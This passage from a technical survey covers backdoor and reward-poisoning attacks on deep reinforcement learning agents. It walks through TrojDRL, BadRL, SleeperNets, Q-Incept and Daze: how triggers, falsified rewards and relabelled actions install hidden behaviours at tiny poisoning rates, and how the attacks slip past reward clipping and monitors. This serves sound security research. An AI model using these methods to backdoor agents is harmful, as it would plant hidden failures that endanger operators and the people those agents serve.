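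3. The attacker sets the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and to −1 if it didn't.
4. The learner trains on this step together with thousands of untouched ones.

The penalty matters as well as the bonus, because an actor-critic learner reinforces an action only if it did better than the critic expected. Suppose a Breakout agent takes the target action in a quarter of triggered frames, and its choice doesn't affect later rewards. With a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other, the average reward in a triggered frame is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so the target action has an advantage of 1.5 and the others have an advantage of −0.5. If the attacker gave +1 after every action, the average would be 1 and every advantage would be zero, so the agent would learn that triggered frames are valuable but wouldn't learn to prefer the target action in them.

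In the strong version of the attack, the attacker also overrides the agent's choice. It forces the target action in half of the triggered frames and a different action in the other half, so the learner sees many examples of both even if its own policy would almost never pick the target action. The weak version changes only frames and rewards, and has to wait for the agent to try the target action. (The published pseudocode changes the reward only after a target action, which would remove the penalty, but the text describes both changes.)

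Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack in Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Crazy Climber. After an attack on as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames (0.025%), the agents took the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered frames. Because the researchers scaled rewards to between −1 and 1, each change was at most 2, so the total perturbation was at most 40,000, or 0.0005 per step. By comparison, the adaptive target attack needed an average of 1.2 per step to teach the expert policy in CartPole.

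They report that the agents still played at a state-of-the-art level without the trigger. For Breakout, they also counted how many frames passed before the agent lost a life:

| Breakout agent | Trigger on every frame | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong targeted attack | 24 | 660 |
| Weak targeted attack | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted attack | 20 | 741 |
| Not attacked | 723 | 613 |

About 20 frames pass between hits of the ball, so an agent that sees the trigger tends to miss the next ball. The differences in the last column mean little, because its standard deviations range from 364 to 549 frames. In the untargeted attack, the attacker forced a random action in each triggered frame and rewarded it with +1, which taught the agent to act erratically. This attack took more poisoned frames than the targeted ones. The weak attack did as much damage as the strong one, so in Breakout the attacker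 didn't need to control the agent's actions.

### Poisoning fewer frames

Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2024), reduced the poisoned share to 0.003% or less, about an eighth of TrojDRL's. Their attacker first estimates the game's action values in a simulator, and then gives each state an *attack value*:

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger)$$

The attack value of a state is what the agent loses by taking the target action a† once, instead of the best action, and then playing well again. Suppose a† in Breakout is to stand still. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, moving might be worth 5 and standing still 2, so the attack value is 3. If the ball is at the far end of the screen, the two actions might be worth 5 and 4.95, so the attack value is 0.05. The attacker poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest seen so far, much like the quantile rule in VA2C-P.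 The false rewards are plus or minus the smallest positive reward in the game.

The attacker also tunes the trigger pattern to maximise the mutual information between the gradient from a frame with the trigger and the gradient from the same frame without it. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This tuning is meant to make ordinary training strengthen the backdoor, whereas training on clean frames could make the network forget an arbitrary pattern.

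The comparison below gives both attacks the same tiny budget:

| Game | Frames poisoned | Success, BadRL | Success, TrojDRL | Return kept, BadRL | Return kept, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 26.8% | 100% | 94.9% |
| Qbert | 0.002% | 100% | 35.3% | 93.9% | 78.0% |
| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% | 15.9% | 99.2% | 95.5% |

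TrojDRL's success rates in Breakout and Space Invaders are about what an agent choosing actions at random would get, so it apparently installed no backdoor with this few poisoned frames. It had worked in the same games with about ten times as many. The number of poisoned frames an attack needs therefore depends on the game, and is very small for Pong.

BadRL also uses the trigger sparingly after training. In Breakout, Cui and colleagues inserted it in 0.47% of frames, and the agent's return fell by 84.9%. TrojDRL's trigger appeared in 1.04% of frames in the same test and lowered the return by only 3.1%.

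The attacks behind these results need more access than the ability to falsify rewards. The main version of BadRL overrides the agent's actions, and the attack was less successful when Cui and colleagues limited the attacker to changing frames and rewards. They call their attacker black-box because it doesn't know the learning algorithm, but *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) points out that tuning the trigger requires gradients from the victim's policy network.

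With a hand-made trigger, BadRL's choice of states had a 47.2% success rate on a PPO agent in Qbert, against 98.4% for the weak version of TrojDRL, which poisons frames regardless of their attack value. Training most strongly discourages the target action in the states where it does the most harm. Choosing those states makes the trigger more damaging after training but the backdoor harder to install.

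### Why one fixed reward can't suit every task

TrojDRL and BadRL both give a fixed reward of +c for the target action and −c for any other. Rathbun and colleagues use two small examples to prove that no fixed c can work in every task.

In the first, the trigger appears at a point where the agent can either take the target action, which earns only the bonus c, or refuse and receive a reward of c on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, obeying is worth c. Refusing brings an immediate penalty of c and then 99c in later rewards, for a total of 98c, so the agent refuses. An attacker could raise c, but there is always another task with larger rewards, so no value of c works for every task. In a single game, a large enough c can still make the target action best.

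The second example shows the danger of a large bonus. Two routes lead to the same goal, but the slow one passes through one extra state. The trigger appears at random on a share β of steps, so the slow route gives the agent one more chance to earn the bonus. If the bonus and the reward for reaching the goal are both c, the slow route has the higher expected return when γ > 1 − β, and the agent learns to take it even when no trigger is present.

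With γ = 0.99, this requires a trigger on more than 1% of steps, far more than the Atari attacks use. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the trigger appears on 0.03% of steps, the bonus would have to exceed 33 before the agent preferred the slow route. Atari attackers can avoid this problem because small bonuses are enough. In Highway Merge, a driving simulator, TrojDRL used a bonus of 40 on 0.5% of steps. The attack succeeded only 57.2% of the time, and the agent kept 91.4% of its normal return.

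SleeperNets instead calculates a different reward for each triggered step:

$$\check R(\tilde s, a, s') = \mathbb{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s')$$

Here s̃ is the state with the trigger, and the first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it didn't. The second term cancels everything the agent can expect to earn afterwards. Suppose that obeying leads to a state worth 2, refusing leads to a state worth 10, and the true reward for this step is 0:

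| Action | Fixed reward | Reward plus future | Dynamic reward | Reward plus future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 1 + 1.98 = 2.98 | 1 − 1.98 = −0.98 | 1 |
| Refuse | −1 | −1 + 9.90 = 8.90 | 0 − 9.90 = −9.90 | 0 |

The agent does not take the attacker's target action when the poisoned rewards are fixed, but it does when they are dynamic, even though the reward for that action is negative. With dynamic poisoning, future rewards no longer affect this choice, however large the game's rewards are.

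Cancelling future rewards also makes the triggered frame look much worse than the clean one, which could teach the agent to avoid the states that come before it. The attacker therefore raises the previous step's reward to compensate. In the example, the frame is worth 9.9 without the trigger and 1 with it, so the attacker adds 0.99 × (9.9 − 1), or about 8.8. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with both corrections, the best policy under attack always obeys the trigger and still plays the original game optimally.

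The attacker doesn't know V(s′), so it waits for the episode to end and estimates the value by adding up the discounted rewards that followed. It must then alter the stored episode before the victim trains on it, which requires control over the training process. In practice, the attack also scales the two terms of the formula with adjustable constants.

On Atari, all this made little difference. The figures below are averages over three runs of PPO with 0.03% of frames poisoned and "move right" as the target action:

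| Attack | Success, Breakout | Success, Qbert | Return kept, Breakout | Return kept, Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDRL, weak version | 99.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| BadRL, hand-made trigger | 99.3% | 47.2% | 84.4% | 100% |

The return figures are capped at 100% and had standard deviations of up to 24 percentage points, so small gaps between them aren't meaningful. The table also shows each attack at its best setting, chosen from six for SleeperNets and two for each of the others. However, SleeperNets succeeded almost completely in all but one of its settings in these games. Dynamic rewards helped in the four other tasks, where SleeperNets also reached 100% success and TrojDRL's success ranged from 57.2% to 97.5%.

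Rathbun and colleagues also let the attacker skip poisoning while the backdoor was working perfectly. This lowered the share of poisoned frames in Breakout to 0.001%. To do the same, a real attacker would have to keep testing the agent with the trigger during training.

### Rewards within the game's normal range

Dynamic rewards can be easy to spot. In Qbert, where the learner normally receives rewards between 0 and 1, SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Clipping rewards to the normal range would remove most of the false signal, and flagging values outside that range would catch the attack with no false alarms.

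Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the attacker to rewards between the lowest and highest the game has given so far. In the example above, the attacker can at most give a reward of 1 for obeying and 0 for refusing. Obeying is then worth 2.98 and refusing 9.90, so the agent refuses. Forcing the agent to take the target action, as the strong version of TrojDRL does, doesn't help the attacker, because it changes how often the action appears in the data but not what follows it.

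Their attack, Q-Incept, changes the learner's record of what it did. The attacker trains its own DQN on the agent's experience to estimate which actions were good. After each episode, it does the following:

1. Select a small share of steps, favouring those where the action was much better or much worse than usual.
2. Add the trigger to the frame.
3. If the action was better than usual, replace it in the record with the target action.
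4. Set the reward to the maximum if the record now shows the target action, and to the minimum otherwise.
5. Adjust the previous reward to compensate, within the same limits.

In the example, the attacker picks a step where the agent made the good move and reached the state worth 10. The attacker relabels that move as the target action and gives a reward of 1, so taking the target action when the trigger is present appears to be worth 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. The agent has never experienced the target action's real result in that situation. After training, when the trigger appears, it takes the target action and ends up in the state worth 2.

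Every attack in the next table had to respect the limits on rewards. The learner was PPO, and the success rates are averages over five runs:

| Game and target action | Frames poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert, move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| | 0.1% | 100% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Frogger, move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| | 0.1% | 89.5% | 45.9% | 44.0% |
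| Pacman, do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| | 0.1% | 60.1% | 42.7% | 48.9% |
| Breakout, do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| | 0.05% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |

TrojDRL's results in Qbert suggest that it relied heavily on the penalty. In the SleeperNets experiments, its weak version reached 88.2% with rewards of +1 and −1 and 0.03% of frames poisoned. Here, with rewards of 1 and 0, it reached 22.5% with ten times as many poisoned frames. Kiourti and colleagues considered −1 a normal reward because it was within their scaled range, but Qbert never gives one. Most of the drop probably came from halving the gap between the rewards for obeying and refusing.

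In Frogger and Pacman, the two older attacks did worse with more poison, possibly because the extra triggered frames gave the learner more evidence that the target action leads to a bad outcome, which a bonus of 1 couldn't outweigh. In Frogger, for example, moving down at the wrong moment can end the attempt at once. Every attack worked in Breakout, where the paddle can often stay still for many frames without consequences.

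Q-Incept also needs a minimum amount of poisoning to work reliably. In Qbert it succeeded 98.3% of the time with 0.03% of frames poisoned, about 4,500 of 15 million, but only 21.1% of the time with 0.01%. In some games, it is unclear how much the attack harms normal play. In Pacman, the agent attacked by Q-Incept at the higher rate scored 583 without the trigger, while the agents on which the other attacks had mostly failed scored about 670. The standard deviations were between 116 and 282, so the difference could be due to chance.

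Rathbun and colleagues also attacked a DQN agent in Qbert, where the comparison with an unattacked agent is clearer:

| Share of data poisoned | Success | Score without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13,724 |
| 0.5% | 92.6% | 14,092 |
| 1% | 88.5% | 13,574 |

In this test, the attacker altered steps after the learner sampled them from its replay buffer, because changes made earlier might have become outdated as the policy changed. Like the SAC version of VA2C-P, this attack requires internal access to the training process.

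In these experiments, false rewards on triggered frames were enough to install a backdoor in games such as Breakout and Qbert when the attacker could choose them from a wide range. When the rewards had to stay within the game's own range, they were enough only where the target action reduced the agent's return very little. In the other games, the attacker also had to falsify the record of actions. This requirement was tested most directly outside Atari, in a simulated network-defence task, where Q-Incept succeeded 93% of the time with falsified actions and less than 5% without them.

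### A backdoor from rewards alone

All the Atari attacks add the trigger to the agent's training frames, so none of them is a pure reward-poisoning attack. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids altering what the agent sees during training by using triggers that occur naturally but rarely. In CartPole, for instance, the trigger is the cart being more than 0.5 units to the right of the centre. The attacker changes only rewards during training, then activates the backdoor after training by falsifying the cart position the agent observes. The paper tests the attack on CartPole with a DQN learner and on Hopper and Walker2d with PPO, but not on any Atari games.

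The attacker first trains a normal agent of its own. The target policy copies that agent everywhere except in triggered states, where it takes a harmful action, such as pushing the cart further right. The attacker then looks for the smallest reward changes that make the target action better than every other action by a margin ε. It trains two networks on the learner's experience, one for the reward changes and one for the action values it wants the learner to end up with. The attacker does not need to know the transition probabilities or the learning algorithm.

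| Task | Margin ε | Return without the trigger | Return with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.01 | 2,696 (−22.6%) | 963 (−72.1%) |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 3,410 (−2.2%) | 610 (−82.3%) |
| Walker2d | 0.25 | 3,378 (−4.6%) | 962 (−71.3%) |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 2,635 (−25.6%) | 507 (−84.9%) |

The percentages compare each result with a normal agent in the same condition. With the margin that worked best for Hopper, the Walker2d agent lost a quarter of its normal return, so an attacker who couldn't try several margins might reveal the attack.

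A separate test in CartPole compared the method with three simpler attacks, including a fixed penalty for non-target actions. Under all four attacks, the agents scored at least 490 out of 500 without the trigger and at most 16 with it. The new method made smaller reward changes in triggered states, with an intensity of 1.64 against 4.0 to 10.0 for the others. It does this by spreading small changes over states without the trigger, where they influence the action values through the Bellman equation. For a task as easy as CartPole, the added complexity makes the attack harder to notice but no more effective.

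### Why a backdoor is easier to install than a whole policy

A backdoor conflicts with the true task only when the trigger is present. If the attacker poisons 0.03% of frames, the agent still learns to play well from the other 99.97%, which helps the attacker because a good score hides the attack. An attacker teaching a whole policy has to counteract the true rewards wherever that policy differs from the policy that maximizes them.

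The agent also loses little by obeying a trigger. During training, the trigger usually appears on isolated frames, so the agent loses at most the difference in value between its best action and the target action on one frame, and can play normally on the next. BadRL calls this difference the attack value, and in Breakout it is often close to zero. An agent that follows a whole target policy loses the difference on every frame.

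The network's task is also easier, because it has to connect one distinctive pattern with one action, whatever else is on the screen. This resembles VA2C-P's "always go right" target, but here the rest of the agent's behaviour can stay the same. Because the agent keeps playing normally, it visits the same kinds of states, so the attacker doesn't have to deal with training data that shift as the attack takes hold.

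A success rate of 100% means less than it sounds. Rathbun and colleagues measure it by recording a normal episode, adding the trigger to every frame and checking which action the agent would choose. This tests the agent in situations that a competent player gets into, but not in those that follow after it has repeated the same action for several seconds. This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants the agent to fail, as the survival times in Breakout show. An attacker who wants the agent to carry out a different plan would need it to choose the right action in each new situation, and the Atari backdoors give no evidence that false rewards can teach that from screen images.

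## What limits these attacks in practice?

In the experiments so far, the task could be poisoned, the learner was ordinary, and the attacker had direct access to the rewards. Outside a laboratory, any of these conditions can fail.

### Which tasks can an attacker poison?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact answer for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, each pair of a state and an action has a list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a), and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

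$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta, \qquad P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,P_i(s')$$

Here θ is a list of d reward parameters, which may differ between steps of an episode, and each P_i is a probability distribution over next states. If the features are weights that add up to 1, each action is a mixture of d basic actions, and its reward and next-state distribution are weighted averages of those of the basic actions. Action values are also linear in the features. The features can be any function of the state and action, including the output of a neural network. A table is the special case where each state-action pair has its own feature.

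With shared features, the attacker can't set each false reward separately, because changing θ changes the reward of every action whose features overlap. The test therefore looks for false reward parameters that meet three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action is worth at least ε more than any other action.
- The rewards of the target actions in those states stay as they are.
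- The parameters stay within a fixed size.

Let ε\* be the largest ε that the attacker can reach. Finding it is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently when states and actions are finite. The theorem is that the task is attackable if and only if ε\* is above zero. When it is, the attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target, as in the tabular attacks. If ε\* is zero or below, any successful attack needs a total perturbation that grows in proportion to the length of training.

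### An example with a heater

Suppose a heater has three settings whose true rewards are 0.9 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.3 for high. Low has features (1, 0), high has (0, 1), and medium is an equal blend, (½, ½). The true parameters are then θ = (0.9, 0.3). If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can do the following:

| Target | Best false rewards (low, medium, high) | Margin ε\* | Attackable? |
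|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0, 0.15, 0.3 | 0.15 | yes |
| Medium | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | no |

The medium setting's reward is always the average of the other two settings' rewards, so it can't exceed both. Adding later steps to the task doesn't help the attacker, because the medium setting's next states are also a blend of the other two settings' next states, so its action value is still an average.

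"High" also stops being attackable if the target policy requires a different action elsewhere. Suppose each episode starts in one of two rooms with identical heaters, and the attacker wants high in room A and low in room B. Both are now target actions, so the attacker must leave the reward for high at 0.3 and the reward for low at 0.9, which fixes both parameters at their true values. In room A, high is still worth 0.6 less than low, so ε\* is −0.6. This is another reason a constant target such as "always go right" is easy to teach.

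The condition is less strict if the attacker would accept any of several policies. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to sets of acceptable policies, as long as all the policies in a set visit the same states. An attacker in the one-room task who would accept either medium or high can aim for high.

The protection also depends on the learner. One that keeps a separate entry for each setting would be misled by false rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 and choose medium. A learner that assumes linear rewards can't represent this pattern, and its best fit to equal amounts of data gives all three settings about 0.53. A task is defined as "attackable" only if the attack works on every no-regret learner, so a task counts as robust if even one such learner resists. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which estimates action values by linear regression and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.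 A deep network that learns different features might still be vulnerable.

### How well did the test predict real attacks?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximate deep learning tasks as linear MDPs with CTRL, a method based on SAC that learns features under which rewards and transitions are roughly linear. CTRL uses contrastive learning, training a network to tell real next states from decoys. The team then solves the quadratic program on these features.

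CTRL's results vary from run to run, so the same task can come out as attackable in one run and robust in another. Runs were repeated until every task had 100 attackable and 100 robust runs, and a learner was then attacked for 20,000 episodes in each one. The attacker knew the linear model. The target policies came from agents trained on altered reward functions.

| Task | Target behaviour | Predicted attackable, target learned | Predicted robust, target not learned |
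|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (a grid world) | never reach the goal | 98% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | hold the pendulum out sideways | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were good, though in MountainCar 12% of the agents in supposedly robust versions learned the target behaviour anyway.

A second measure checked whether the attacker's total perturbation grew more slowly than the length of training. The results matched the prediction in 92% to 100% of cases, but the test is lenient. It fits a straight line to the total over the first 500 episodes and checks whether later totals mostly fall below that line. An attacker that perturbed rewards by 10 per episode at first and 9 per episode after that would pass, even though its total would still grow linearly with the length of training.

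In these results, the labels "attackable" and "robust" apply to one learned version of a task such as HalfCheetah, not to the task itself. Producing both attackable and robust versions took early stopping and hand-tuned settings, and the versions CTRL learns become more alike as it converges. The victim algorithms, LSVI-UCB and CTRL-UCB, both rely on linear features, which PPO and DQN do not, so the experiments built in much of what the theory assumes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original task.

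The test is also sensitive to errors in the features, which someone attacking a deep agent would have to estimate. In small synthetic tasks, even a little noise in the features often changed the verdict, while noise in the transitions never did. Noise in the reward parameters rarely changed the verdict when ε\* was far from zero. When ε\* was within 0.1 of zero, the verdict stayed the same in only 60% of cases at the highest noise level.

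They also designed an attack that doesn't require knowing the linear model. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy to collect data about it, then uses those data to work out penalties for the other actions. Under certain technical assumptions, the total perturbation grows like T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, so a run 100 times as long needs only about 32 times as much poison. But the bound has large multipliers. With 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps per episode, it comes to more than 300 million for 20,000 episodes, while altering every reward as much as possible would total only 200,000. The bound therefore describes a trend but can't be used to estimate how much poison a real attack needs.

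### Learners with plasticity interventions

Most of the attacks in the earlier experiments targeted standard versions of the learning algorithms. Modern agents often include extra components to counter *plasticity loss*, the tendency of a network to become worse at learning new things as training goes on. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, tested how seven of these interventions affect backdoors:

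- **Weight clipping, Shrink & Perturb and ReDo** act on the network's weights directly. Clipping caps them, Shrink & Perturb scales them down and adds a little randomness, and ReDo resets neurons that have become inactive.
- **Spectral normalisation, weight decay and layer normalisation** keep the network's weights or internal signals within a moderate range.
- **Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM)** looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

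The study tested these interventions and an unmodified baseline with every combination of four attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and a newer one, UNIDOOR), 47 backdoors in nine control tasks, and three random seeds. The attacker either poisoned the agent while it learned from scratch or downloaded a trained agent, trained it further with poisoned data, and republished it. Including combinations of interventions, the study covers 14,664 cases.

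The interventions did little to weaken the attack on agents poisoned from scratch. Layer normalisation had the largest effect, lowering the attack's success rate by about 9%. For agents poisoned after training, weight clipping lowered the success rate by an average of 17% and spectral normalisation by 12%. Weight clipping also lowered the poisoned agents' performance on the normal task by 20%, a drop that a trainer might notice. The interventions barely affected unpoisoned agents.

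SAM had the opposite effect. The figures below are for three simulated robots poisoned after training. Plastic, SLac and SSW are combinations that include SAM.

| Intervention | Attack success | Performance on the normal task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.745 |
| SAM | 0.326 | 0.814 |
| Plastic | 0.368 | 0.724 |
| SLac | 0.417 | 0.816 |
| SSW | 0.418 | 0.915 |

Even the highest success rate here is far below the near-perfect rates on Atari. Results also varied between cases, with a spread of 0.157 around the baseline of 0.178. But SSW more than doubled the success rate and made the agent better at its normal task, so a trainer would have even less reason to suspect an attack.

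Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network stores a backdoor. The link between trigger and action seems to depend on a few unusually large weights, which clipping shrinks. An agent that is still learning can rebuild the link quickly, but a trained one is less able to. A backdoor also makes the loss very sensitive to small changes in the weights. SAM amplifies updates from these sharp regions and moves the network to a flatter one, where later training is less likely to erase the backdoor.

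They suggest monitoring this sharpness to detect attacks, since its range during training was more than seven times as wide in poisoned agents as in clean ones. But normal sharpness varies considerably between tasks, which makes it hard to set a threshold. SAM also removes most of the extra sharpness, so the monitor would be weakest for the learners that are easiest to backdoor.

The study covers only backdoors that a trigger activates. A whole target policy shapes the agent's behaviour in every state, so it probably isn't stored in a few weights that clipping could remove. It is still unknown whether SAM would help an attacker teach an agent such a policy.

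### Learners built to tolerate corrupted rewards

Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to still learn well if an attacker corrupts part of their data. Most of these guarantees cover tabular problems or bandits, which are tasks with a single state. For deep agents, Xu and colleagues discuss a policy-gradient method by Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun (2021), whose guarantee holds in a simplified setting with linear action values and a finite set of actions. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on deep learning tasks, using an attack that reverses the sign of the rewards.

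Xu and colleagues argue that reversing rewards is too weak an attack, and that withstanding a weak attack can create a false sense of security. When their attacker altered 1% of TD3's rewards in Hopper, reversing them reduced the learner's return by about 10%, while another attack, action evasion, reduced it by 95%. Part of this gap arises because reversing a reward under a good policy changes it by about 7, while action evasion changes it by 25. Reversal was about as weak in HalfCheetah, where it harmed DDPG less than changing rewards at random times did.

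The objection doesn't prove that the 2021 method fails, because Xu and colleagues didn't run their attacks on it. Later experiments haven't settled the question. In 2024, Xu, Gumaste and Singh compared their policy contrast attack with reversed rewards, but on offline learners that were not designed to withstand corrupted rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention defences such as robust training and attack detection, but chose to attack undefended learners. Sun and colleagues, and Xu and Singh, also ran their targeted attacks only on ordinary learners. A useful test would run the adaptive target attack on a corruption-tolerant deep agent, with a total perturbation large enough to install the target policy in an ordinary agent.

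### What the attacker has to reach

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *inner-loop* attackers, who act while the agent interacts with its environment, from *outer-loop* attackers, who can change the stored training data afterwards. An outer-loop attacker can see how an episode turned out before choosing the poison, but often needs malware that can read and write memory on the victim's machine. An inner-loop attacker has to decide at each step without knowing what comes next.

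| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| VA2C-P | whole rollouts and the learning algorithm | rewards, states or actions before the update |
| SleeperNets | finished episodes | stored frames and rewards |
| Adaptive target attack | each state and action as it happens | that step's reward |
| Daze (described below) | actions sent to the simulator | what the simulator does and shows |
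| InfrectroRL (described below) | the finished network | its weights |

VA2C-P falls between the two groups because it intercepts a rollout on its way to the learner but, like an outer-loop attacker, sees the whole rollout before acting. The adaptive target attack is an inner-loop attack and needs the least information of the three reward-based attacks in the table. In practice, these attacks depend on who can change the rewards at all.

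Xu and colleagues motivate their work with agents that learn from human feedback, such as robots and recommender systems, where a user can deliberately give false rewards. Such a user needs no access to the trainer's computers but typically controls only a small share of the feedback. If a rater judges a random 2% of the steps, a penalty of Δ for departing from the target behavior averages out to 0.02Δ per departure. Teaching a CartPole agent always to push right takes an average penalty of about 2 per left push, so this rater would have to subtract 100 from rewards that are normally 1. A rating scale with a fixed range would prevent that. Users acting together, or a user whose ratings train a personal agent, would have much more influence.

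In federated training, several participants train copies of the same network on their own data, and a server averages their updates. A dishonest participant controls all of its own rewards, sees its whole rollouts and receives the current network from the server, which is the access that the white-box version of VA2C-P needs. But averaging weakens the poison's effect. In the two-action example, with rewards of 1 and 0, a lone learner changes its preference if the attacker subtracts more than 1 from the better action's reward. With ten equal participants and one attacker, the nine honest updates push the other way, and the attacker has to subtract more than 10. The server could also detect an update far larger than the rest, or limit the size of each.

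Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an untrusted simulator with a compromised reward channel as a practical case of reward poisoning, but Rathbun and colleagues point out that many simulators have no such channel. The robot physics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet, for example, receive actions and return states, and the trainer's own code calculates the rewards. A malicious developer of the physics engine could therefore neither see nor change the rewards. However, researchers often download standard benchmarks as complete environments that include the reward function, and a malicious developer of one of these could change the rewards.

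### A backdoor without reward access

Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack called Daze for a simulator that can't touch the rewards. It works as follows:

1. On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator carries out an ordinary action instead, as though the trigger had never appeared.
3. If the agent responds with any other action, the simulator ignores it and carries out random actions for several steps. It marks these "dazed" states with a second pattern, such as added noise.
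4. After each dazed step, the random actions continue with a fixed probability. Otherwise, the agent regains control.

If that probability is 0.9, a disobedient agent loses control for 11 steps on average. If it normally earns a reward of 1 per step and random actions earn 0.2, disobeying reduces its total reward by about 9, while obeying doesn't reduce it. The agent therefore learns to obey the trigger, even though the trainer's code calculates every reward correctly. Marking the dazed states lets the agent tell them apart from normal ones, which should keep the bad outcomes from distorting what it learns about normal play.

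The simulator doesn't know which action the agent would have chosen without the trigger, so a practical version has to work around this in step 2. The proof that the best policy obeys the trigger also assumes that acting at random is never optimal. This holds for almost any task worth training on, but the penalty is weak wherever a few random actions do little harm. In MuJoCo and Atari tasks, Rathbun and colleagues report that Daze did as well as or better than earlier backdoor attacks that could alter rewards. They also trained a backdoored agent in simulation to cross an intersection without hitting another robot, then transferred it to a physical robot, which accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared.

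Daze trains an agent to take a single action when it sees a trigger. A similar simulator could in principle teach a whole target policy by dazing the agent whenever it departs from that policy and secretly carrying out good actions whenever it obeys. The agent would appear to perform well in the simulator, but anywhere else it would carry out the attacker's policy and fail. Because the failure wouldn't depend on a trigger, the first real test would expose the attack.

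### Backdoors in components and finished networks

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (published in 2026) presents two attacks that don't need to intercept rewards during the victim's training. In the first, TrojanentRL, the attacker hides the backdoor in the rollout buffer, the part of the training software that stores the agent's experience. The buffer receives the agent's original observations, so it can detect the trigger in them without any change to the network's other layers. The backdoor survives retraining the agent from scratch because the compromised buffer is still in use.

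In the second attack, InfrectroRL, the attacker edits the weights of a trained network directly, without training, validation or test data. In tests on six Atari games, both attacks performed about as well as the best training-time backdoors. InfrectroRL also got past two leading defences against backdoors in deep reinforcement learning.

The rollout buffer is also where an attacker would need access to run VA2C-P without intercepting data on its way to the learner. Anyone who controlled that component could plant a lasting backdoor instead of computing thousands of small reward changes. Similarly, someone who can download an agent, retrain it and republish it already controls every reward in the retraining. They could teach it a whole target policy with their own ordinary reward function and would have no reason to keep the changes small. A limited budget for altering rewards matters mainly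 to an attacker who can reach the reward signal but little else. Among the cases above, this best describes people who give feedback.
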